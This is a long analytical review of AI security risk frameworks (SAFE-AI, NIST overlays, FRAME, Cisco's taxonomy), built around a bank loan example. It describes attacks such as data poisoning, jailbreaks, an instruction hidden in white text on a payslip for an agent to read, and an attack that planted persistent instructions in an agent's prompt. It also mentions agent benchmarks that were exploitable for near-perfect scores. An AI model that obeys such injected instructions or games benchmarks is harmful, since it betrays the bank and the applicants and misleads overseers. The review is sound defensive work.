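Volunteers answered most of these questions. Grosse and colleagues recruited unpaid participants for both surveys through personal contacts and online communities. Nine people who looked at the 2022 questionnaire declined because they thought they knew too little or found the topic irrelevant, so the survey probably overstates awareness. Two large multinationals refused to take part in Bieringer's study after assessing the risk, which left only smaller companies. Mink's freelancers may know less about security than a bank's permanent staff. Most organisations in the larger studies were in Europe or North America.

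Self-reporting adds further errors. To check how carefully people answered, the 2022 questionnaire included an invented attack in which training data deletes the model. Respondents were less concerned about it than about the real attacks, but some still said they were very concerned. The figures on access cover only the channels that practitioners know about, so they would not include access through a server that was badly configured without anyone noticing.

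The biggest limitation of these answers is their age. Nearly all date from 2023 or earlier, before companies used agents widely, and even the 2026 paper recruited some of its professionals at a conference in March 2023. Grosse and colleagues also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT from their survey of 271 practitioners, so a team at the bank that connected a rented language model to a folder of payslips might not have qualified. The finding that most companies keep outsiders away from their training data is also less reassuring for an agent that reads documents from strangers.

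*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compared 59 academic papers with 21 agent systems in commercial use as of April 2026. Most of these products had defences, unlike the companies' models in the older studies, but researchers had paid little attention to the measures they used. Sixteen let people restrict what the agent can reach, 15 asked a person to approve actions while the agent worked, and 14 let people write rules for it. None of the 21 used either of the two approaches researchers studied most: intent anchoring, which roughly means holding the agent to what its user asked for, and trust labelling, which means marking text according to how far the agent should trust its source.

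Wang and colleagues argue that agents still need humans to make decisions about security. That may be true, but counting the products that have an approval button doesn't show how people use the button. A loan officer who has to approve every action the payslip agent takes may soon stop reading the requests, and the bank could still tell an auditor that the control was in place.

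## SAFE-AI, which joins attack techniques to government security controls

Before a US government agency puts a computer system into use, assessors interview the people who run it and check its security controls. An assessor who knows only ordinary software might accept an approval button as a control without asking whether anyone reads the requests. *SAFE-AI*, which Kressel, Perrella and colleagues published through MITRE in April 2025, gives assessors a table of threats to AI systems, the controls that apply to each threat, and questions to ask about those controls. This combined framework links threats, controls and a procedure taken from three existing documents.

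### The three sources

Most of the threats correspond to techniques in MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of recorded attacks.

The controls come from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue from which US agencies choose their security and privacy measures. It has roughly a thousand entries in 20 families, each entry with its own code. SI-10, for example, is in the system and information integrity family and requires a system to check that its inputs are valid. NIST also publishes low, moderate and high baselines, which are starting sets of controls based on how much harm a system's failure would do.

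The procedure is NIST's Risk Management Framework, which federal agencies generally follow for all their information systems. Despite the similar name, it is a different document from the AI Risk Management Framework. It has seven steps, and Kressel and colleagues change three of them:

| Step | What the organisation does | What SAFE-AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate, and identifies controls that its systems share | AI specialists and AI risks |
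| Categorize | Rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Almost nothing |
| Select | Chooses controls, adapts them and records them in a security plan | A table of AI threats and matching controls |
| Implement | Puts the controls in place | Almost nothing |
| Assess | Has assessors check whether the controls work | Interview questions |
| Authorize | Has a senior official accept the remaining risk or refuse to let the system run | Almost nothing |
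| Monitor | Watches for changes in the system and its risks | Almost nothing |

If the bank followed this procedure for its loan model, it would start by finding people who understand AI and reconsidering how much risk it tolerates from AI. It would also check whether the controls that all its systems share, such as its login system, suit the model. These changes affect four of the 18 tasks in the Prepare step.

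In the Select step, the bank's security staff would go through the threats and write down how they plan to implement each control. Renting a language model complicates this, because the supplier carries out part of many controls and the bank does the rest. The government calls these controls "hybrid", and the bank has to work out exactly which parts the supplier covers. CoSAI's shared responsibility framework has a similar aim, but in SAFE-AI an assessor checks the result.

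In the Assess step, the assessors add SAFE-AI's questions to their plan and interview the system's owner. They report weaknesses, the owner fixes what they can, and the assessors check again. The remaining weaknesses go into a plan with deadlines. Kressel and colleagues did not change the reports or most of the procedure, so that assessment teams could work in a familiar way.

### Forty threats and four parts of a system

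The main table has 40 rows, one for each threat. A row describes the concern, lists the controls for each of four "system elements", describes the residual risk and names a related attack technique. The four elements are:

- the environment, meaning the network, computers and storage
- the AI platform, which includes the application, the AI software and the operating system
- the AI model
- the AI data used to train and tune the model

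The same control can appear under several elements, with different questions for each. AC-06, for instance, requires that people and programs have only the permissions they need. Under the data element, the assessor asks who can access the training records. Under the platform element, one question is how the organisation keeps a language model from having too much autonomy.

Some rows are about ordinary problems such as power failures and inadequate backups. Others cover threats that the three threat-modelling methods missed in the test by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues. Excessive agency has its own row, and supply chains have four, one each for models, data, tools and the environment. A team that works through the table would therefore consider the supplier of its language model even if nobody had drawn the supplier in a diagram.

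Kressel and colleagues identify 100 controls that AI may affect. Of these, 85 are already in NIST's baseline for high-impact systems, and 52 are also in its baseline for low-impact systems. An agency with a high-impact system should therefore have most of them in place before it adds any AI. SAFE-AI mainly contributes new questions to ask about these existing controls.

The 15 controls outside the baselines are easier to overlook. One is provenance, which means recording where a component or dataset came from and what has happened to it since. Another is "tainting", or marking a model or its data so that the owner can recognise a stolen copy.

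### Poisoned training data, from threat to residual risk

The row on data poisoning refers to the ATLAS technique Poison Training Data. Kressel and colleagues warn that an adversary can either compromise an outside dataset or break in and alter stored data, and that the result may be hard to detect. They recommend cleaning and validating all data before use, and testing continually. The row lists six controls. For the clerk who falsifies repayment records at another company, the interview would go roughly like this:

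| Control | Question for the developer | Effect on the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| SC-07, boundary protection | How do you monitor and control connections to outside networks? | None, because the records arrive through an approved connection |
| SC-08, protection of data in transit | How do you detect changes to data during transmission? | None, because the clerk edits the records before sending them |
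| AC-14, actions allowed without identification | Who can reach the training data, and how do they prove who they are? | None, because the clerk works elsewhere |
| CM-07, least functionality | How do you restrict access to the training data? | None, for the same reason |
| SI-10, input validation | How do you check that nobody has tampered with the training data? | Probably none |
| SI-04, system monitoring | How do you detect poisoned data, including data poisoned before you acquired it? | Depends on the method |

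For SI-10, the expected answer "should include things like hashes". A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A hash computed when the records arrive would let the developer detect later tampering, but not the clerk's false defaults, which were already in the file.

The SI-04 question describes the clerk's attack exactly. The expected answer is that the system detects such data "through [methods]", and the organisation fills in the methods. Kressel and colleagues do give one detailed answer about poisoning under the same control. People prepare a test set with known answers, compare the model's results with them, and trace any differences to their source. But this answer is in the column for the model, and the row on data poisoning lists SI-04 only for the data, so an assessor who followed the row strictly would miss it.

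Even this test could miss the clerk's poisoning. Suppose creditworthy applicants from the affected district make up 2.5% of all applications, and the poisoned model refuses an extra 16% of them. A test set of 1,000 applications would include about 25 of these applicants, of whom about 4 would be extra refusals. A model with 90% accuracy already makes around 100 errors on a set that size, and that number can easily vary by 10 between samples. The developer would need to test a larger sample from the district and measure its results separately.

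Kressel and colleagues anticipate this problem in their description of the residual risk. They warn that the "ground truth" data used for checking may be incomplete or unrepresentative without anyone knowing, which would make the checks ineffective. In the row on data supply chains, they add that someone may have compromised a trusted source. SAFE-AI usefully describes, threat by threat, what the controls are likely to miss, whereas Google's framework has a general control for monitoring residual risk.

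The government's procedure also requires a senior official, the authorising official, to accept that risk or keep the system out of use. At the bank, the equivalent manager would have to sign a document acknowledging that poisoned records might get through. But SAFE-AI gives no estimate of how likely that is or how many applicants it would affect, so the manager would have little basis for the decision.

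### Altered documents and false identities

Several details suggest that MITRE developed SAFE-AI with the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), in mind. Federal tax information is one of its examples of sensitive data, and the row on evasion mentions forms that bypass an "IRS gatekeeper". Another row covers people who change a document's numbers or formatting to mislead Google's DocumentAI, which extracts information from documents.

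This makes the framework a good match for the bank's payslip agent. The row on altered documents lists input validation, monitoring of accounts for unusual use, detection of forbidden information, and failing safely. Account monitoring might catch a broker who submits dozens of applications from one account. For the remaining risk, Kressel and colleagues suggest that people review some of the documents. They don't mention comparing the payslip with the employer's records, although the bank could reasonably count that as input validation.

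The row on indirect prompt injection covers the hidden instruction in white text. Its controls include limited permissions, monitoring and scanning for malicious instructions. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that these offer only limited protection, because an instruction can come from any source the organisation doesn't control.

A few of the expected answers are specific enough to stop an attack. Under identity proofing, for example, the expected answer for an organisation that identifies people by their faces or other biometrics is that the person must be physically present. This requirement would have blocked the criminals who used a virtual camera to show a video to the Shanghai tax system.

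Most answers are templates, though. The answer on human review is that it takes place for "[selected processes]" under "[conditions]". An organisation could truthfully give this answer even if its loan officer approved every request without reading it. The answer on robustness is that the organisation regularly tests its models against attacks by "[methods]", with no required result. Under NIST's own assessment procedures, assessors can also examine records and run tests. A thorough assessor could therefore check the loan officer's approval log for requests approved within a second, but SAFE-AI includes no instruction to do this.

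### Whose goals SAFE-AI serves

Kressel and colleagues set aside fairness, equity, explainability and reliability because they consider these "not directly related" to security, but they don't apply the exclusion consistently. Their list of 40 threats includes "AI bias", and its entry mentions discriminatory treatment of certain groups. They also expect assessors to ask how the organisation audits a model's predictions for "fairness and equity".

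That question could help the creditworthy applicants from the poisoned district more than anything in the row on data poisoning, because a proper answer would include results for different groups. But SAFE-AI doesn't define fairness or name the groups to compare. An organisation that read only the statement of scope might skip the question.

Excluding explainability mostly affects the loan officer and the applicant, who need to understand a score to notice that something is wrong with it. With reliability left out, the assessor has no particular reason to ask about payslips that the agent misreads when no one is attacking it. Kressel and colleagues reproduce a NIST list of 12 AI risks that includes confident but false output and overreliance by users, but their table has no row for either.

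One rule gives past borrowers some protection. If a model changes after exposure to sensitive data, the organisation must assume that the model now contains that data and protect the model accordingly. This matters because developers usually build software on less secure machines and then move it to more secure ones. Under the rule, the bank couldn't retrain its loan model on real borrowers' records and then copy it to a poorly protected test server. The rule doesn't stop membership inference, which isn't named in any row or question.

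Whose harm counts is decided earlier, in the Categorize step, which SAFE-AI leaves largely unchanged. Under NIST's rules, an agency rates a system by considering harm to individuals as well as to its own operations and property, then chooses a baseline set of controls according to the rating. If the bank rated the loan model only on its own possible losses, it might start with fewer controls than the applicants and past borrowers need.

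The framework also assumes an organisation that already works like a federal agency, with a security plan, trained assessors and an authorising official. The bank has its own risk managers and auditors and could adapt the procedure, but a small company that licenses a chatbot would have to set up most of this structure. Some answers make little sense outside the US government, such as the one that the organisation stores its AI data only within the United States, an odd requirement for a European bank.

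### No published trial

Kressel and colleagues report no trial of SAFE-AI, and no independent evaluation seems to have appeared since. There is also no public account of an agency using it, although the traces of the IRS suggest it grew out of practical work. It's therefore unknown whether assessors who use the questions find more weaknesses than those who don't. A fair test would give two groups of assessors the same system with several planted flaws, and give SAFE-AI to only one group.

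The table also relies on ATLAS as it stood in December 2024, before MITRE added techniques such as poisoning an agent's memory. Several rows, including indirect prompt injection and excessive agency, would apply to the OpenClaw attack that planted lasting instructions in the agent's system prompt, but none describes instructions that persist from one task to the next.

Monitoring is another weak point. Many rows call for continual testing, and some descriptions of residual risk depend on it. Yet Kressel and colleagues consider the Monitor step largely unaffected by AI and leave the task of planning a monitoring strategy unchanged. NIST has since recommended continuous monitoring and updating. If the bank assesses its payslip agent once and then changes the guardrails every month, the assessor's report will soon be out of date.

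### NIST's control overlays

MITRE wrote SAFE-AI partly because NIST had not yet adapted its control catalogue to AI. NIST has since begun to do so with overlays, which adjust the general catalogue for a particular kind of system by adding controls, removing them or explaining how to apply them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA already had an overlay for the government's most valuable systems, and Kressel and colleagues reproduce that overlay's list of controls in an appendix.

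NIST published a concept paper in August 2025. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, the plan came out of feedback at a workshop on the Cyber AI Profile, a separate NIST project. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
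- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

Three of these fit the loan example. The bank uses predictive AI to score applicants and a single agent to read payslips, and an outside firm develops the loan model. For developers, NIST (2025) proposes matching the catalogue's controls to its own existing guidance on secure software development and on preventing the misuse of powerful models. That could save the loan model's developer from following several overlapping sets of instructions.

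Progress has been slow. In January 2026, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI and asked for comments by 13 February on its structure, level of detail and choice of controls, to inform the first full public draft. In early December, the outline was still the last document on NIST's list for the project. The most visible change since the outline's release has been to the title, in which NIST replaced "AI Systems" with "Super Intelligence Systems" on 20 October, after an executive order required agencies to use the new term.

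The overlays will draw on the 2025 edition of NIST's classification of attacks. NIST's newer draft concentrates on agents, so the two overlays for agents may need to change before NIST finishes them.

NIST says the overlays will focus on protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of "information and users". The clerk's attack violates integrity, but the applicants are not users in the ordinary sense. NIST has yet to publish the controls that would determine whether the developer has to look for the attack's effects in one district.

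### The Cyber AI Profile

The Cyber AI Profile is broader but less detailed than the overlays. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Many private companies use this framework, which is a general list of security outcomes, so a bank is more likely to know it than the federal procedure behind SAFE-AI. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8596) by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, dates from December 2025. NIST divides the profile into three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that adversaries carry out with AI. Only the first overlaps much with SAFE-AI. The third would cover a broker who uses an image generator to forge payslips, even if the bank had no AI of its own.

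Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion held that month. Participants asked for a consistent vocabulary, guidance on specific risks, and worked use cases. They also discussed how stable the profile would be. Companies need stability because they build budgets, contracts and training around such documents, but MITRE now updates its catalogue of attacks every month.

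NIST held three more online sessions in April and May, the last on how usable the profile is. In mid-November the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, still had the status "Reviewing Comments".

The bank could eventually use the profile to decide which security outcomes matter most and the overlays to choose controls for them. Neither project has produced anything final, so for now SAFE-AI is the more complete guide from attacks to controls in NIST's catalogue. Like SAFE-AI, the overlays may not cover the route from the payslip agent to the loan model. The agent and the model fall under separate use cases, and none of the five use cases is obviously about an agent that supplies data to a predictive model. The bank would have to apply both overlays and test the connection itself, for example by submitting payslips with hidden instructions and checking whether the scores change.

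## FRAME and the scoring of risks for a particular system

SAFE-AI would give the bank 40 threats, but no order in which to deal with them. The right order depends on the bank's system. An attack that needs thousands of queries matters a great deal if anyone on the internet can query the loan model, but very little if only loan officers can. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a program that produces such an order. Someone who knows the system, but not necessarily adversarial machine learning, fills in a questionnaire, and the program returns a ranked list of attacks, each with a score from 0 to 10.

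### From a questionnaire to a score

The user first chooses one attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions with that attacker in mind. Eleven are about how severe various harms would be. One of these fits the bank closely because its example is an attacker who makes a financial model flag transactions from one region as high-risk. Eighteen are about conditions that make attacks easier or harder, such as how easily the attacker can submit inputs and how often the developers retrain the model. The last four are about the model and its data. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system, and FRAME converts the answers about harms and conditions into numbers between 0 and 1.

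FRAME then uses a table of nearly 80 attacks, many of them variants of one another. Shapira and colleagues built the table from the literature with help from specialists, and it links each attack to the conditions the attack requires and the harms it causes. For example, evasion by trial and error requires access to the model's inputs and some feedback from the model, while ordinary data poisoning requires a way to alter the training data but no access to the inputs.

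The success rates come from experiments published since 2010. ChatGPT extracted them from the papers, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8. If some experiments match both the attack and the system exactly, FRAME uses only those. Otherwise it loosens the criteria step by step and gives closer matches more weight. For example, if experiments on similar financial models average 80% with a weight of 2, and a broader group averages 65% with a weight of 1, the estimate is (2 × 80% + 65%) / 3 = 75%. FRAME will probably have to use looser matches for a loan model, since 56% of the publications are about computer vision.

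The score combines these ingredients:

feasibility F = product of the scores of all the conditions the attack requires

rescaled feasibility N = (log(F + ε) − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

likelihood L = N × R

impact I = 1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × …

score S = 10 × L × I

R is the success rate, and h₁, h₂ and so on are the severities of the harms the attack causes. The small number ε prevents the program from taking the logarithm of zero. "Lowest" and "highest" are the smallest and largest values of log(F + ε) across all attacks. If an attack can be digital or physical, FRAME calculates a likelihood for each route and combines them as 1 − (1 − L₁)(1 − L₂).

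The paper's impact formula lacks the "1 −" at the beginning, so a worse harm would lower the score. The text describes the opposite, so the omission is probably a misprint.

FRAME gives some attacks a risk score of zero regardless of the formula's result. For instance, if the attacker sees only approvals and refusals, FRAME rules out every attack that needs the model's numerical outputs.

### The loan model, worked out by hand

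Suppose the brokers have paid the clerk to help them, so the attacker can submit applications and alter repayment records. The bank offers instant quotes online. The figures below are illustrative.

Evasion by trial and error depends on four conditions. The attacker can easily submit inputs (0.8) but sees only the decision (0.5). The bank does basic checks on applications (0.5), and the developers built some of the features by hand (0.5). The product of these scores is F = 0.1. Tampering with the model's parameters is impossible, so that attack has F = 0. With ε = 0.0001 and logarithms to base 10, the lowest logarithm is −4. Evasion is the easiest attack and has the highest, about −1, so N = (−1 + 4) / (−1 + 4) = 1. With a success rate of 0.75 and a severity of 0.8, the score is 10 × 1 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 6.0.

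Poisoning aimed at one group of applicants depends on more conditions. If their values multiply to 0.01, N = 0.67. Membership inference depends on the same conditions as evasion, plus access to data resembling the training set (0.5), so F = 0.05 and N = 0.90.

The last two columns show the effect of changing how people reach the model. In one case, the bank closes the quote page and takes applications only in branches, which lowers the score for access to inputs from 0.8 to 0.2. In the other, the bank uses the model only to review existing loans from its own records, so outsiders can't submit anything.

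| Attack | Success rate | Severity | Score with online quotes | Score with branches only | Score with no outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion by trial and error | 0.75 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Targeted poisoning | 0.60 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Membership inference | 0.60 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0 |

Without outside access, poisoning moves to the top, which is the right order. The bank should then spend its money on checking repayment records.

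The scores themselves are harder to defend. Moving applications to branches makes evasion four times less feasible, but its score stays at 6.0 because the easiest attack always gets N = 1, and evasion is still the easiest. The score for poisoning rises from 3.2 to 4.0, although poisoning is no easier for the clerk than before. A manager who compared the two reports might conclude that closing the quote page had made the bank less safe. The scores also depend on the choice of ε. If it were 0.00000001, poisoning would score 4.1 rather than 3.2 in the original system.

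The ranking also depends on who answers the questions about harm. The bank rated the harm from membership inference at 0.4, but a past borrower might rate it at 1, which would raise its score to 5.4 and put it second.

### Six systems and three experts

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six systems in use at different organisations. Developers and researchers who worked with each system filled in FRAME's questionnaire, then said whether they agreed that the attacks it ranked highest were the most significant. Three specialists in adversarial machine learning also rated the results.

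| System | Attacker | Top attack | Score | Experts' rating for accuracy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of product reviews | Someone posing as a buyer | Evasion | 5.984 | 9 |
| Malware filter for email | Outside sender | Evasion | 7.48 | 9 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | Malicious devices | Backdoor poisoning | 7.0 | 10 |
| Ranking of product images | Seller | Evasion | 7.48 | 8 |
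| Control of a satellite's beams | Infected devices | Evasion | 7.389 | 10 |
| Relevance of products in searches | Seller | Evasion | 5.984 | 8 |

The developers agreed with the ranking in all six cases. The experts' ratings averaged 9 out of 10, and they were similarly positive about most of the individual attacks. But they rated reconstructing training data from the product search model 2 out of 10 for relevance, and FRAME had also given that attack a low score, about 1.5.

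The expert ratings support FRAME less strongly than they appear to. The experts saw FRAME's output before they judged it, which probably made agreement more likely. They also gave one joint rating for each item, so the results don't show how far they agreed with one another. A stricter test would have each expert rank the attacks alone, without seeing FRAME's scores, and then compare the lists. The evaluation also did not include attacks on any of the systems.

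The literature may have added less to these scores than FRAME's design implies. The same type of evasion scored 7.48 against both emails and images, and 5.984 against both kinds of product text. Since 5.984 is exactly 80% of 7.48, FRAME may have used the same feasibility (1) and success rate (0.748) for all four, with only the owners' answers about severity differing.

The experts recommended adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, because monitoring may catch an attacker who needs many. The answer could change the order of the bank's risks, since loan applications are expensive to fake in large numbers.

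For a system with several models, Shapira and colleagues suggest completing a questionnaire for each model and merging the results into one list. But FRAME rescales feasibility separately for each assessment, so a 6 for one model may not mean the same as a 6 for another. FRAME would also not identify the risk to the bank from instructions hidden in payslips, because its table of attacks does not include prompt injection.

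### What FRAME leaves to the bank

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that FRAME does not recommend countermeasures suited to the system. They note that a language model could suggest generic ones, but these would not account for the system's operational constraints or the effect on its performance.

FRAME updates the ranking after a defence is in place by multiplying the old score by the attack's success rate against models with adversarial training. If that rate is 30%, a score of 6.0 falls to 1.8. This counts success twice, because the old score already includes the original success rate. Replacing the original rate of 75% with 30% in the loan example would give 2.4.

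A more serious problem is that the scores for privacy attacks stay the same. Duddu and colleagues found in their survey that adversarial training makes membership inference easier, so its score should probably rise. A bank that relied on the updated list could harm its past borrowers' privacy without seeing any change in the scores.

### Scoring safeguards instead of attacks

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) earlier proposed scoring an organisation's safeguards. An assessor gives each asset a value from 1 to 100 and each safeguard an implementation score S from 0 to 1. Fixed weights from 0 to 5 express how much a safeguard contributes to confidentiality, integrity and availability, with separate weights for preventing incidents and responding to them. The assessor also rates each safeguard's importance to each asset from 0 to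 5.

In their example, a storage system and robust training both protect the confidentiality of one asset. The storage system has a weight of 2 and a relevance of 2, for a product of 4. Robust training has a weight of 4 and a relevance of 5, for a product of 20. The storage system thus provides 4/24 of the protection and robust training 20/24. An organisation that fully implements robust training and half implements the storage system scores 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.5 = 0.92 out of 1. The method then weights each asset's score by the asset's value.

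Breier and colleagues also deal with cost, which FRAME does not:

cost = ((2S − 1)³ + 1) × (cost of full implementation) / 2

Under this formula, costs rise quickly at first, level off, and rise steeply again near full implementation. Raising a safeguard's score to 0.8 costs about 61% as much as implementing it fully. The organisation looks for the combination of scores with the lowest cost per unit of protection. In an example with three safeguards, the best scores are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which together cost about 55% as much as implementing all three fully.

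This is closer to what a manager with a budget needs, but Breier and colleagues assumed the shape of the cost curve, invented the example and did not report a trial in a real organisation. The weights can also mislead. The example credits robust training with protecting confidentiality, but adversarial training, the most common form of robust training, can expose information about past borrowers.

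The method also does not specify a particular attacker. If the bank closed its quote page, the scores would change only if the assessor counted the closure as a safeguard or revised the ratings. In FRAME, one questionnaire answer would remove every attack that needs queries.

### Rules that a computer can check

Both methods depend on people's opinions of their own systems. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, try to reduce that dependence. In their proposal, an assessor uses files that anyone can inspect, such as configuration files and scan reports, to score up to 62 controls from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), following written descriptions of each level. A program then calculates how feasible each MITRE ATLAS technique is, also from 0 to 3.

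ATLAS links its techniques to mitigations, and Huang and colleagues link the mitigations to their controls. Some controls are mandatory for a mitigation, and others are alternatives to one another:

strength of a mitigation = the lower of (weakest mandatory control) and (strongest alternative control)

They also divide each technique's mitigations into core and optional ones. If any core mitigation is missing, feasibility is 3. It is 0 only if every core mitigation has a strength of 3 and every optional one has a strength of at least 2.

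Suppose the core mitigations against copying the loan model through queries are access control and query limits. If the service has excellent logins (3) but no query limit (0), feasibility is 3, because logins cannot make up for the missing limit. Adding a limit for each customer (2) lowers feasibility to 1, if no optional mitigation is missing.

Huang and colleagues used a solver, software that searches for counterexamples, to check the rules for every possible combination of control scores. All 302 checks passed, including checks that every combination gives a result and that strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible. FRAME would fail a check similar to the last one, since closing the quote page raised the score for poisoning. The checks prove that their program follows its rules consistently, but not that the rules describe real attacks correctly.

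The trial covered five open-source AI projects, 54 techniques and the 15 controls for which public files could provide evidence. When Huang and colleagues raised as many as eight controls to the maximum in the calculation, the total risk index fell by between 7% and 18%, but every project still had at least one technique at the highest feasibility level. They also made two real improvements to copies of two projects, adding a list of software components and automatic code scanning. In each project, one technique moved down one level.

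The scoring still depends partly on human judgement. Two assessors independently scored two of the projects and gave the same score in 60% of cases. When they disagreed, their scores nearly always differed by one level, which Huang and colleagues consider unlikely to change the results much. But in 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor scored a control as absent and the other did not. For a core mitigation, that difference alone can decide whether a technique gets the highest level.

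People also decide which controls count as mandatory. When Huang and colleagues treated every control as mandatory, all five projects got the worst possible result, before and after the improvements. They also gave every technique the same impact in the trial, because public files don't show who would suffer from an attack.

Files provide better evidence about some threats than about others. A file can show that the loan model's developer limits queries, but a clerk's false entries look like genuine repayment records. None of the 15 controls in the trial was about training data.

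### Whether anyone can measure AI security

*No Security Meter for AI* (2026), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, argues that there is no measurement of AI security of the kind a score of 6.0 appears to provide. The institute, which produced the earlier list of 78 design risks, objects mainly to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Publishing a benchmark can contaminate it, because its questions may end up in training data. The institute also cites UC Berkeley research in which eight prominent benchmarks for agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing any tasks.

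Even a sound benchmark might test the wrong thing. Security is a property of a whole system, and a model that does well on security tasks, such as finding flaws in code, can still be easy to attack. Gary McGraw, a co-founder of the institute, made the same distinction to Fortune (2026), which reported that even what it means to measure an AI system's security was unsettled. In *On AI Security*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) called the paper a "good report" and quoted its summary, including the warning that there will be no "security meter for AI".

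Independent evidence supports part of this objection. In *Security Experts Uncover Major Flaws in Hundreds of AI Benchmarks*, Quinn reports that researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities reviewed more than 440 AI safety benchmarks and found that most relied on vague definitions.

FRAME takes its success rates from laboratory tests of other people's models, similar to the tests used in benchmarks. Surveys of real deployments have found that such tests often give the attacker more access than companies do. Nobody has shown that attackers succeed more often against systems that score 6 than against those that score 3.

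The Berryville Institute recommends good assurance processes instead, as in software security, where companies moved from attacking finished programs to assessing how developers build them. This avoids false precision, but a developer can follow a good process and still deliver a model that the clerk has poisoned.

A defender of FRAME can reply that the bank needs only a ranking to decide what to work on first. In the loan example with online quotes, the success rate of evasion would have to fall from 75% to below 40% before poisoning ranked above it, so the bank can put evasion first even if it doubts the 75% figure. Second place is less certain, because it depends on whether the bank or a past borrower rates the harm of membership inference. Rerunning the calculation with different answers would show which positions are stable.

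The reply works for choosing a priority, but not for dividing a budget. Suppose an income check costs €200,000 and would halve the risk of evasion, while a check of repayment records by district costs €50,000 and would halve the risk of poisoning. On FRAME's scores, the income check removes 3.0 points and the district check 1.6, so the district check removes about twice as much risk per euro. That comparison is valid only if evasion's score of 6.0 represents nearly twice as much risk as poisoning's 3.2. To avoid relying on that assumption, the bank could try both checks on a small scale and count how many forged applications and planted defaults each one catches.

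## One shared taxonomy or a table of equivalents

A bank that used several frameworks would find the same attack under different names. The instruction hidden in a payslip is NISTAML.015 in NIST's taxonomy, LLM01 on OWASP's list and AML.T0051 in MITRE ATLAS. The bank's security staff, auditors and suppliers could discuss the same problem without realizing it. One solution is to write a new taxonomy that absorbs the others, as Cisco did in December 2025. Another is to leave the originals alone and publish a crosswalk, a table that matches the entries of one framework to those of another. OWASP released a large one in September 2026.

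### Cisco's single taxonomy

Cisco's Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework has four levels. The first three contain 19 objectives (attackers' goals), 40 techniques for reaching them, and 112 subtechniques, which are variants of the techniques. The lowest level, procedures, is the exact tools and steps, such as a particular way of encoding a forbidden request. Cisco doesn't catalogue procedures because there are too many and they change too fast.

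The levels suit different readers. In Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security*, executives work with objectives, security managers with techniques, and engineers with subtechniques. A director could ask what the bank does about data privacy violations (OB-008), and an engineer could answer with the results of a membership inference test (AITech-8.1).

The framework joins four kinds of problem that others tend to treat separately:

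- Attacks on models include poisoning, extraction and membership inference.
- Misuse of agents includes planting false memories and impersonating a trusted agent. A separate list covers 14 threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting language models to outside tools.
- Supply-chain threats come in 22 types, from malicious code inside a model file to tampered labels in training data.
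- Harmful content has 25 categories, such as hate speech, malware and unauthorised financial advice.

Cisco includes harmful content in its framework because attackers often use technical methods to obtain it. For example, someone may use a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, to make a chatbot write malware. Cisco recommends testing whether each of the five jailbreak subtechniques can produce each of the 25 categories of content, which makes 125 combinations.

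The 25 categories fit a little awkwardly into the taxonomy. Cisco lists them as subtechniques under an attacker's objective, and they make up more than a fifth of the 112. One of them is hallucination, where a model states something false without anyone attacking it. Cisco acknowledges that harmful output doesn't always come from an attack, but still classifies it under attacks.

### Why Cisco found the others incomplete

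Cisco graded the existing frameworks on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | MITRE ATLAS | NIST's taxonomy of attacks | OWASP's lists | Cisco's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety | No | Partial | No | Yes |
| AI security | Yes | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| Whole life cycle | Partial | Yes | Partial | Yes |
| Several agents, and tools | No | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Images, sound and other inputs | No | Partial | No | Yes |
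| Supply chain | Partial | Partial | Partial | Yes |
| Unified integration | No | Partial | No | Yes |

Cisco objects that ATLAS relies on documented attacks rather than possible future ones, and that it doesn't prescribe controls. In Cisco's view, NIST's taxonomy is technically sound but gives security teams little help with daily work. NIST itself warns that its terms are not exhaustive. OWASP's lists each cover only ten risks and give little detail on how an attack unfolds.

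Some of this comparison is fair, but Cisco chose dimensions that closely follow its own design principles, and "unified integration" nearly describes its project. The "No" for ATLAS on agents and tools is also too harsh, since MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents three months earlier.

Cisco's framework also has gaps. Its Adversarial Evasion objective has six subtechniques, with names such as "tool-scoped evasion" and "targeted model fingerprinting". None of the names clearly fits a broker who adjusts the figures on a loan application until the model approves it. Cisco also includes fairness in its definition of AI safety, but none of its 25 content categories is for unfair treatment of a person, so the taxonomy has no obvious place for the harm to creditworthy applicants whom a poisoned model refuses.

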